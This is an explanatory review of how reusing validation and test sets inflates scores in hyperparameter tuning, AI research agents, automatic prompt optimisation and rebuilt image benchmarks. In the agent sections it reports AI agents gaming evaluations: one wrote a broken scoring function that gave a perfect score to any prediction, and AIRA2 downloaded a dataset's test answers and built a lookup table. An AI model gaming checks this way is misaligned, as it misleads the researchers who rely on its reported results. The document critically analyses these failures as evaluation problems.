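None of this is strong evidence about adaptive tuning. Bayesian optimisation fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings, and uses it to choose the next one. In the 2021 workshop paper *Overfitting in Bayesian optimization*, Makarova and colleagues saw the test performance of elastic nets drop while their validation scores were still improving, according to Schneider and colleagues. Makarova's group proposed stopping the search early, using a rule that compares the surrogate's confidence bound with the variance of the cross-validation score.

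Schneider and colleagues compared two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, with random search over 250 configurations. The odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3, but when overtuning occurred, its relative size was about a quarter smaller with both. HEBO's selection loss was about 0.2 points lower than random search's, and SMAC3's was about the same as random search's. The adaptive methods therefore did no net harm in these data, and HEBO helped. Adding Makarova and colleagues' stopping rule to HEBO reduced the size of overtuning by about another quarter. This was a small absolute reduction because the comparison used five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild.

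Schneider and colleagues also summarise a study by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) on 64 datasets, which separates the part of the optimism gap caused by picking the top score from the part caused by the optimiser adapting to the visible set. Larger validation sets shrank the first part, but the second could persist and tended to grow with the number of iterations. Bayesian optimisation again had a larger gap than random search and slightly better test performance. An older study by Fabris and Freitas (2019), on 17 datasets, found no significant link between the number of iterations and the gap, so I would not rely heavily on the reported growth with iterations.

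### Agents that write machine-learning code

A hyperparameter search chooses settings from a space that a person has defined. An AI research agent has far more freedom because a language model writes the complete training program, runs it and uses the score to decide what to change. It often also writes the code that calculates the score.

Researchers commonly test such agents on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. An agent wins a medal if its final submission would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treated the agent as a search over programs and varied both how the agent chose the next program to work on and the kinds of edit it could make. Hambardzumyan and colleagues later reported, in their work on AIRA2, that the medal rate in that study would have been 9 to 13 percentage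 points higher if the final program had been chosen by test score instead of validation score.

This apparently large selection loss is an upper estimate. Picking by test score and then counting medals on the same test set credits the test pick with its luck on that set, which is the same one-sided comparison as $\Delta$ above. Medals also make the number harder to interpret, because a tiny difference in score near the bronze threshold can decide whether a program wins a medal. The figure does show that the agents had quite often already written a program that would have won a medal, and then submitted a different one.

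#### A hidden, fixed visible set

Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta built the agent AIRA2 partly to solve this problem. They had seen reports that agents get worse if they search for too long, and they wanted to know whether overfitting was responsible. AIRA2 keeps a population of programs and gives them to eight workers, each with its own graphics processor. A worker edits one program or combines two, and better-ranked programs are more likely to be chosen, which makes the tuning strongly adaptive.

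Before the search began, they split the labelled data of each competition three ways, at random and only once:

- Agents could see the training set, 80% of the data, and used it to fit their models.
- The search set, 10%, supplied the score that guided the search. Agents never saw its labels.
- The selection set, the last 10%, served only to choose the final program after the search had stopped.

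The system ran each worker's program in a separate container, calculated its score on the search set and returned only that number. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the whole arrangement Hidden Consistent Evaluation. For comparison, they also ran AIRA2 without it, letting agents make their own validation splits, write their own scoring code and report their own results.

They tested both versions on 30 competitions with three seeds each. The main measure was percentile rank, the percentage of other leaderboard entries that a submission would have beaten.

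| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, fixed evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents' own evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives the differences as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, which doesn't match these figures from its results table, but the effect is large either way. Each entry at 24 and 72 hours has a standard error of 3.4 to 4.3 points, so the difference between two entries has a standard error of about 5.5 if they are independent, and less if the difficulty of the shared competitions cancels out. The hidden version also had a fifth less training data, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

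The evidence for a decline is much weaker. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that performance degrades over time without the hidden evaluation, and they describe a curve that peaks early and then falls. But between 24 and 72 hours, the average went from 56.8 to 56.3, with a standard error of more than four points on each number, and the share of runs with at least a bronze medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. The peak of a noisy curve is also partly due to chance. "Stagnates", the word they use elsewhere in the paper, is a better description.

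#### Was the problem noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that earlier studies mistook noise in the evaluation for overfitting. Their best evidence comes from choosing the final program from the same searches in two ways, once using the search set, which had guided the agents for three days, and once using the untouched selection set. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving even for programs chosen using the search set. If the agents had overfitted to the search set, it should have become less reliable for choosing programs than a clean set of the same size.

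I find this fairly convincing for searches of this length, but they were not very long. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working on one processor can try between one and 20 programs a day in the heaviest competitions. At that rate, eight workers would try roughly 24 to 480 programs in three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also say that true overfitting may become a problem once agents have more compute. Bertran and colleagues suggest that it may stay small because agents' natural strategies are highly compressible.

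"Noise" is also too broad a word for the cause, because ordinary noise makes a score too high without making the winner worse, whereas rare false successes can make it worse. The paper describes one such false success, from a competition to predict whether the first of two chatbots had won, the second had won, or they had tied. An agent stored the outcomes as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly zero for any predictions. An ordinary search would keep that program as its best forever, since no other program could beat a perfect score.

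The hidden evaluation removes such bugs, but it also removes lucky splits, stops agents from reporting their own scores, and uses separate data for the final pick. The ablation switches all of this on or off together, so we can't tell from it how much each part contributes, or whether keeping the split *fixed* helped. In the random searches, changing the holdout split led to better choices, which is a reason to doubt that it did. I suspect much of the improvement came from taking the scoring code away from the agents, but someone would have to test that change separately.

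After the hidden evaluation, the program AIRA2 submitted was still about four percentile points below the one with the best test score. This gap is an upper estimate of the selection loss, for the same reason as before.

Hiding the test labels within an experiment does not help if the agent can find them on the internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 tasks taken from recent research papers, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code for those 11 solutions, they found that only six were clean. In a task on questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score, compared with the best published score of 0.78. Neither a larger test set nor a smaller tuning budget would have prevented this contamination.

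### Six agents on the same tasks

AIRA2 is one system, whereas *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or more private. Every agent used the same language model and code editor and got 100 steps, with three rounds per task. The agents saw only validation scores. At the end of each round, the software took the program with the best validation score and tested it once on held-out data.

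Improvement here means the gain over the starting program as a fraction of the distance between the best and worst possible scores. The agents' average test improvement ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 for the second version of The AI Scientist, which searches a tree of programs, to 0.045 for OpenEvolve, which evolves a population of them. That difference was between 13% and 30% of each agent's average test improvement.

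Zou and colleagues took the absolute value of each difference between validation and test results, so a program that did better on the test data adds to the gap as much as one that did worse by the same amount. The result therefore doesn't mean that up to 30% of the gain was overfitting. If the differences were normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.04, the average absolute gap would be 0.032, in the middle of the observed range, even with no optimistic bias. The measure also counts any result below the starting program as zero, so it can't show that an agent made things worse. With a single test per round, we can't tell whether an earlier program would have done better on fresh data.

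Autoresearch, the greediest of the six agents, had only the fourth-highest gap (0.033), even though it keeps an edit only if it strictly improves the validation score, a rule that seems likely to accumulate lucky gains. On average it found its best validation score at step 91 of 100, so it was still improving near the end. Its average test improvement of 0.192 was practically tied for first, so any overfitting did not keep it from ranking near the top.

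### Tuning the agent itself

Developers also tune the agents themselves. They try different prompts, memory systems and rules for choosing the next experiment (together called the agent's *scaffolding*), and keep whatever scores best on a benchmark. Each candidate is an entire agent and each test item is an entire task, so the visible set is tiny. FML-bench has 18 tasks, and AIRA2's main experiment had 30.

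AIRA2's percentile rank after 24 hours has a standard error of 3.5 points. If a developer tried ten equally good versions with independent errors, the best version's rank would be about 5.4 points too high on average. The real inflation should be smaller because the versions would face the same competitions and share much of their error, but differences of a few points between agents are common in this literature.

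Toledo and colleagues tested several combinations of search rule and edits on a smaller version of MLE-bench, and the best one raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. Because 47.7% is the highest of several scores on the same benchmark, part of the eight-point gain may be an optimism gap. The new agent may still be better than the old one, but we can't say how much of its lead would hold on other competitions.

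Zou and colleagues openly describe a clearer example of adaptive scaffold tuning. After running six agents on 18 tasks, they noticed that greedy search did well where small edits often helped and stalled where they rarely did. They then built a seventh agent that starts greedily and switches to a broader search once it stops improving. On the same 18 tasks, it scored 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six. The idea is sensible, and they call the support for it preliminary. But they tested the agent on the tasks they had used to design it, and its lead of 0.015 is small, so I would want to see results on new tasks before relying on it.

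Repeating a run and keeping the best result is also a way of tuning against the test set. An earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), ran each agent three times and reported only the best of the three results by test score. For three normally distributed results, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. In the 2026 version, which averages the runs instead, Autoresearch scored 0.375 on a continual-learning task, with a spread of 0.230 between runs. Reporting the best of three would typically have given about 0.57. Agents with more variable results gain more from reporting the best run, so the practice can change the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

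## Do tuned prompts keep their gains on fresh items?

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tuned the prompts of three language-model agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Two variants each got 16 of 24 items right, but their accuracies differed by 8.3 percentage points (ten items) on 120 held-out items.

A tie like this is not surprising. If the variants disagree on a fifth of all items and the better one is 8.3 points more accurate overall, it would still tie with or lose to the worse one in about a quarter of random 24-item samples.

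Even 120 items are few for comparing several prompts. Ji tested seven alternatives to the original prompts. Rewriting the prompt of the agent that plays the sceptic raised held-out accuracy by 5.8 points, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons. A replication found a gain of 5.0 points, which makes a real improvement more likely. Every configuration got the same 49 of the 120 items wrong.

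### How automatic prompt optimisation works

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a second language model, called the optimiser, to rewrite the prompt. A typical search repeats the first three of these steps for a fixed number of rounds.

1. The optimiser proposes a new version of the prompt.
2. The model that does the task (the solver) answers a set of items with the new prompt, and software marks the answers.
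3. The optimiser reads the items that went wrong, often with the solver's reasoning and the correct answers, and uses them to write the next version.
4. At the end, the software returns the version with the highest score on a validation set.

A prompt optimiser reads questions and answers as well as scores, unlike a hyperparameter search. In a side experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), an optimiser tuned a prompt for deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law. Accuracy on 64 test questions rose from 69% to 73% when the optimiser had no access to them, and to 95% when it received them as feedback.

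These searches often use only a few dozen items because every candidate has to answer every scoring item, and one answer from an agent can take more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Lumer and colleagues limited a whole search to 240 agent runs and used 168 of them to score seven candidates on 24 validation tasks. Scoring one candidate on 500 tasks would have exceeded that limit.

The optimiser can also process only a limited amount of input at once. Lumer and colleagues cite a report by Decagon (2026) that the optimiser works best with about 20 to 100 examples, but they did not test different numbers themselves.

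That range may suit the examples an optimiser reads, but it is a poor guide to how many items a developer needs to choose the winner. Suppose the candidates' population scores average about 70%, with a standard deviation of three points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. By the earlier formula for the surviving share, the winner keeps about 30% of its apparent lead over the average candidate when chosen on 25 items, 63% on 100, and 90% on 500. The developer could show the optimiser a few dozen examples and score the finalists on several hundred others.

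### Seventeen rewritten prompts

In their main experiment, Mitra and Mahmud optimised prompts for five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, competition mathematics and privacy. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts over at most three rounds, and two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, used them to answer the benchmark items. Each run had 14 to 32 validation items and 30 to 66 test items. The optimiser never saw the test items.

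Of the 19 runs, 17 returned a rewritten prompt. These prompts gained 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on the test items, so about two-thirds of the average gain survived. Grouping the paper's individual results by what happened on validation gives these averages:

| Validation score | Prompts | Average change on validation | Average change on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 12 | +11.8 points | +6.1 points |
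| Stayed level or fell | 5 | −1.6 points | +3.1 points |
| All | 17 | +7.9 points | +5.2 points |

Prompts whose validation scores were high by chance tend to end up in the first row, and those whose scores were low by chance in the second. Anyone who looked only at successful searches would therefore overestimate how much of a typical gain disappears.

Three of the 12 prompts that gained accuracy on validation lost accuracy on the test set, each by a net one item (out of 30, 49 and 66). These losses are too small to show absolute degradation. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 items, the second run also lost one item.

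The overall difference of 2.7 points between the validation and test gains is also uncertain. It varied so much from prompt to prompt that its standard error is about two points. It is also unclear whether choosing by validation score caused the difference, which averaged 4.3 points in the eight runs where the software returned the last version and only 1.2 points in the nine runs where it returned the version with the best validation score. Another possible cause is that the optimiser read validation items from the second round onwards, which could have inflated validation scores without any selection.

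Many more individual answers changed than the small changes in accuracy suggest. For GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay questions, the rewritten prompt raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test questions, it corrected seven answers but made six correct ones wrong, for a net gain of one.

Mitra and Mahmud found a more consistent decline in a follow-up experiment on the hearsay questions. They ran ten further searches with GPT-4o-mini, five with a report on which answers the previous edit had fixed or broken and five without it. Validation accuracy rose by 4.8 points with the report and 2.4 without it, but test accuracy fell by 5.3 and 5.7 points respectively. The developer would have done better to keep the original prompt. However, all ten searches started from the same first rewrite and used the same questions, so they don't show how often tuning has this effect.

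To check whether the optimiser had copied benchmark items into the prompts, Mitra and Mahmud also searched the 19 final prompts for eight-word sequences that appeared in the benchmark data. Sixteen prompts contained none, and the other three contained only a generic mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false answer options. This rules out long verbatim copying but not paraphrase, although the optimiser's instructions forbade paraphrasing items.

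### A research agent tuned on 24 tasks

Lumer and colleagues tested their tuned prompts on 500 tasks, enough to measure the gain much more precisely. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. It uses one prompt to plan and write the report and another to search. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant to the claims and support them, and whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models judge relevance and support.

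The GEPA optimiser reads full records of agent runs, along with written comments on each part of the score. It keeps several candidates that do well on different tasks, so the search does not depend on a single top scorer.

In the main search, the average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107. On the 24 validation tasks, the gain was 0.202. Two more searches with different random seeds gave similar results:

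| Search | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three test gains were statistically significant. On average, half of the validation gain carried over to new topics. In the main search, 287 test tasks improved, but 147 got worse and 66 did not change.

The chosen prompts scored 0.874 on validation and 0.781 on the test, an optimism gap of 0.093. The difference between the two gains is larger because the original prompts happened to score slightly lower on the validation tasks (0.672) than on the test tasks (0.702). Individual task scores have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of nearly 0.06. With errors of that size, the best of seven equally good candidates would score about 0.08 too high if their errors were independent. The real candidates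 probably shared some errors, which would lower this figure, but selection could still explain much of the gap. Lumer and colleagues also attribute the gap to choosing prompts on a small sample with noisy judges.

#### The memorised answer key

Sections listing training questions with their exact answers and sources make up 52% of the winning planning prompt and 39% of the winning search prompt. This looks like severe overfitting, but these answers could hardly have raised the validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks.

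Lumer and colleagues ran the original and tuned prompts on the 24 training questions to see whether the answer key helped. The tuned prompts gained 0.090, about as much as on the test tasks, so the researchers conclude that the answer key did not help. With 24 questions and one run each, the standard error is about 0.065, so a moderate benefit from it is still possible.

An answer key also had little room to help on this task. Both sets of prompts passed the correct-answer check about 92% of the time on the training questions, and most of the remaining room for improvement was in the citations. In the hearsay experiment, the difficulty was getting the answers right, and reading the test questions helped enormously. An answer key that didn't help on a citation task could therefore still inflate scores on a task that mainly tests for correct answers.

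#### What carried over to new topics

The tuned prompts also contained general rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports the claim. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers, kept the rules, and tested the edited prompts on 100 held-out tasks. The edited prompts gained 0.047 over the original prompts, compared with 0.083 for the full tuned prompts. With only 100 tasks, neither the 0.047 gain nor the difference between the edited and full tuned prompts was statistically clear.

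The optimiser's feedback seems to have mattered more. When Lumer and colleagues replaced the comments on each part of the score with a single number, the average validation score still rose by 0.040, but the score on 120 held-out tasks fell by 0.021. With the detailed comments, the held-out score rose by 0.075. Each version had only two searches, so the negative result is tentative. Still, an optimiser with no explanation of its failures would plausibly find fewer rules that work on other tasks.

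### Reporting a score after tuning

A developer who scores several tuned prompts on unused questions and reports the highest score creates a new optimism gap. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose SIREN, a method for completed searches, to avoid this.

1. Freeze a shortlist of $K$ prompts when the tuner finishes.
2. Take a pool of questions that the tuner did not use and split it at random into two halves.
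3. Calculate each prompt's score $S_k$ on the first half and convert the scores into weights,

$$w_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{S_j/\tau}}.$$

4. Score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average of those scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Step 3 is a soft selection that gives better prompts more weight without choosing a single one. The result estimates how well the developer would do if she picked a prompt at random, using these weights as probabilities.

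SIREN computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that does not rerun the tuner. It calculates how much each question contributed to the estimate, both through the scores in step 4 and through its effect on the weights in step 3. It then multiplies the centred contributions by random draws from a normal distribution and adds them up. Doing this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of questions.

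The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this setting barely favours high scores. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times the weight of a prompt with 30%. The estimate is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist.

#### Results on exam questions

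Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. They tuned prompts for 11 openly available models with random search and with DSPy, a library that optimises prompts automatically. Each search had one of four token budgets, which gives 44 combinations of model and budget for each subject and tuner.

The table shows how many percentage points each of three reported scores was above or below a common reference. The middle column is an average over repeated trials, each of which chose a winner on one part of the pool and scored it on the other.

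| Subject and tuner | Winner on the whole pool | Winner scored on held-out questions | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The first column measures differences from the result of SIREN's own soft rule on the same scores, so SIREN is bound to be close to this reference. These differences of one to three points are easy to mistake for optimism gaps. A winner scored on held-out questions has no optimism gap on average, yet the middle column shows that it still beats the reference by up to 2.25 points. For random search, most of the apparent bias is therefore the best prompt's real lead over the average prompt.

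Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and add a comparison in which each method has its own target. The target for the ordinary winner is the expected performance of a prompt chosen by the highest score. Averaged over all 176 combinations, the winner's score was then 0.22 points too high, instead of 1.85. SIREN's average absolute error was 0.24 points. SIREN also lost its advantage in deciding whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. Against the common reference, the decision was correct in 167 cases using SIREN and 109 using the winner's score, but against their own targets, both methods were correct in 165.

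The figure of 0.22 is probably too low. To calculate the target, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues treated their recorded questions as the whole population. They drew new pools from these questions, found each pool's winner, and looked up its average score across all the recorded questions. The original winner's score comes from the same full set, so any luck in which questions were recorded cancels out, leaving only the selection loss. For ten equally good prompts with 30% accuracy, 1,000 questions and an error correlation of 0.75, the earlier formula gives an optimism gap of 1.1 points. The true inflation probably lies between these two figures.

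One simulation used 500 questions and equally good prompts, so the soft rule and the ordinary winner had the same true score and could be compared fairly. With 50 prompts, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

A developer who plans to use one prompt has little reason to report the average of a shortlist. She would learn more from a final test of the chosen prompt on fresh questions. In a smaller experiment that repeated the tuning on five sets of law questions, the prompt the tuner returned scored 35.2% on separate questions, and the soft mixture scored 34.4%.

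The gains from tuning on held-out questions also differ widely between models. In mathematics, with DSPy and the largest budget, the prompts selected for Qwen2.5-3B averaged 32.0% on held-out questions, compared with 24.9% for its default prompt. Those selected for GLM-4 averaged 24.8%, slightly below its default's 25.5%.

### Can theory guarantee that a prompt will generalise?

The earlier guarantee for fixed candidates needs a list of every prompt the search might choose. An optimiser could write almost any text, so that list is enormous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) follows Akinwande and colleagues (2023) in using a language model to assign some prompts a higher probability than others.

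The simplest version needs only one change to the earlier argument. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that a language model assigns to prompt $h$ before anyone looks at the data. Instead of dividing the permitted chance of failure, $\delta$, equally among the candidates, give each possible prompt the share $\delta P(h)$. For one prompt, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the population error exceeds the visible error by more than $\varepsilon$ to $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

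$$\text{population error} \;\le\; \text{visible error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds for every prompt at once, no matter how many prompts the search tried or how closely it followed the scores.

With 500 questions and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is 14 points for a short, natural prompt with a log-probability of −17 and 29 points for a long, unusual prompt with a log-probability of −83.

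Madras and colleagues use more elaborate bounds from the same family, known as PAC-Bayes bounds. They tighten these bounds by giving the language model a short introduction to the task. An introduction about hate-speech detection, for example, raised the log-probability of the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" from −39.6 to −26.9.

One experiment used between 150 and 300 online comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not. A search for the prompt with the lowest guaranteed maximum error found "Is this hate speech?", which had an error of 13.1% on the tuning examples and 11.2% on test examples. Its guaranteed maximum, at 90% confidence, was 46.8%. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, with an error of 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on test examples. Its calculated maximum was 163%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

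The comparison is only weak evidence that favouring natural prompts reduces overfitting, because the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap. The guarantee is also too loose to help a developer decide whether to use a prompt. Akinwande and colleagues had far more data and, in some settings, obtained bounds within a few points of the true error.

Even a loose guarantee assumes, like the earlier bounds, that future items come from the same source, so it would not cover a move to new topics. The probabilities must also not depend on the items used to calculate the visible error. Madras and colleagues prove a version in which a developer uses part of her data to write the introduction, but only the remaining items count towards the guarantee. One introduction in their experiment is based on prompts from an earlier search, which is safe only if that search used different examples.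 A public dataset is also a problem, because the language model that supplies the probabilities may have seen the items and their labels in training.

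## What do new test sets and hidden leaderboards show about years of reuse?

Nobody can rerun ten years of research on a public benchmark the way a developer can rerun her own search on new questions. Researchers instead study the effect of those years of reuse through two kinds of natural experiment, in which past events supply the comparison. Some build a second test set by following the original procedure and score existing models on it. Others study competitions whose organisers kept part of the test set hidden from the start.

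A model can do worse on a rebuilt set for several reasons. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ be its accuracy on the two sets, and let $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ be its population scores for the two sources of items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}).$$

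The difference between accuracy on the old and new test sets is the sum of the optimism gap, the effect of distribution shift, and sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new items, sampling error is at most about one point in either direction. The other two are hard to separate because the experiment measures only their sum. A hidden set avoids this problem if the organisers chose its items at random, because there is then no distribution shift.

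### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht's group tested 30 models on new CIFAR-10 images in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and extended the work to ImageNet a year later. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost a decade, often tuning their models on the test images.

For CIFAR-10, the group took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original images came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the new images, while paid students had labelled the originals. The resulting set of 2,000 images is CIFAR-10.1, which Fregonara and colleagues later used.

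For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues took photographs from Flickr, as the original team had. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object, with at least ten workers seeing each image. The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues also showed the workers some original ImageNet images, then picked 10,000 new images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

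They scored more than 30 models on the new CIFAR-10 set and more than 65 on the new ImageNet set. Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
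| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Choosing the best-scoring model from a fixed list could not have caused drops this large. The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the measured accuracy of a 93% accurate model has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. The best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score about 0.8 points above its true accuracy, a tenth of VGG's drop. Heavily adaptive tuning could in theory produce a larger gap.

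If it had, the newer models should have suffered most, because their developers had seen more earlier scores. Their lead over older models would then shrink on new images. Instead it grew. In percentage points, the fitted lines were

$$A_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,A_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \quad\text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,A_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \quad\text{(ImageNet)}.$$

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

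Whether this means that better models are more robust, as Recht and colleagues say, depends on the scale used to compare them. The best CIFAR-10 model made nearly three times as many errors on the new images (4.5% instead of 1.6%), while the random-features model made less than twice as many. A simple model in the same paper accounts for both facts. It gives each classifier a skill and each image a difficulty, and assumes that difficulty is normally distributed. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every classifier, and their difficulty varies as much as before, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every classifier, where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. It falls by between 0.42 and 0.47 for each of the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main results. Slightly harder images are therefore enough to produce a slope well above 1, because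 weaker models have more images that they only just classify correctly.

The rankings also suggest that the old test sets remained useful for choosing models. PNASNet dropped from first to third on ImageNet, but its new accuracy matched the new winner's to one decimal place, so choosing the published model with the best old score lost almost no accuracy. The experiment can't show whether researchers had discarded better models before publication because they happened to score poorly on the old test set.

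Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. This inflation would not change the ranking or the slope, and detecting it would require new images drawn truly at random from the same source as the old ones.

### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

The ImageNet drop depended heavily on which Flickr photographs went into the new set. On the matched set, which was meant to be the fair comparison, models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the original. Recht and colleagues built two more sets from the same pool. Models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original when the set contained the ten images in each class that the largest share of workers had selected. They scored 3.2 points lower when the set was sampled from images that at least 70% of workers had selected.

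*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in how the new images were matched to the originals. Each image's selection frequency came from only about ten workers, so it was a noisy measurement. Suppose seven of ten workers select an original ImageNet image and seven of ten select a new Flickr image. The original had already passed a quality check, whereas the Flickr pool contained many poor matches. The Flickr image is therefore more likely to have reached seven by luck, and its true selection frequency is probably lower, which is the same optimizer's curse that affects choosing among prompts.

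To show the size of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues worked through a simplified case. True selection frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution, which is shifted upwards, in ImageNet. If $n$ workers see each image, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

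With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the "matched" set is no better than the unfiltered pool. Using more workers would reduce this share, but using more photographs would not.

They then showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first study, the new images had appeared slightly better, at 73% compared with 71%. The original data also suggested that noise was the cause, because the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points when they repeated the matching with five workers' answers instead of ten.

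Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from 40 answers are still somewhat noisy, so Engstrom and colleagues tried two corrections. A jackknife, which estimates the bias by leaving out one answer at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

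Those 3.6 points include any optimism gap plus the effect of any other differences between the two sets. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) points out that some of the new photographs date from 2012 to 2014, while all the originals are from before 2012. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the drop to images with several valid labels, where a model can correctly name an object and still be marked wrong. So the optimism gap on ImageNet is probably well below 3.6 points, unless some unknown difference makes the new images easier.

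This correction applies only to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for models, so whatever made the new images harder for models did not noticeably affect people. Fregonara and colleagues still attribute most of the drop on both benchmarks to distribution shift.

### Lost digits and new reading questions

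For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, researchers could get much closer to a random draw from the old source. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest went missing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits to a US government archive and worked out how the creators had processed the images. To check the reconstruction, they tested LeNet-5, an early neural network, on the official test digits and on their reconstructed copies. The error rates were 0.82% and 0.81%, compared with 1.08% on the 50,000 lost digits.

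Other methods also did slightly worse on the lost digits. Error rates rose from 1.47% to 1.80% for a support vector machine and from 0.37% to 0.53% for the network VGG-11. But the methods ranked in almost the same order as on the official test set, and the same model was best on both.

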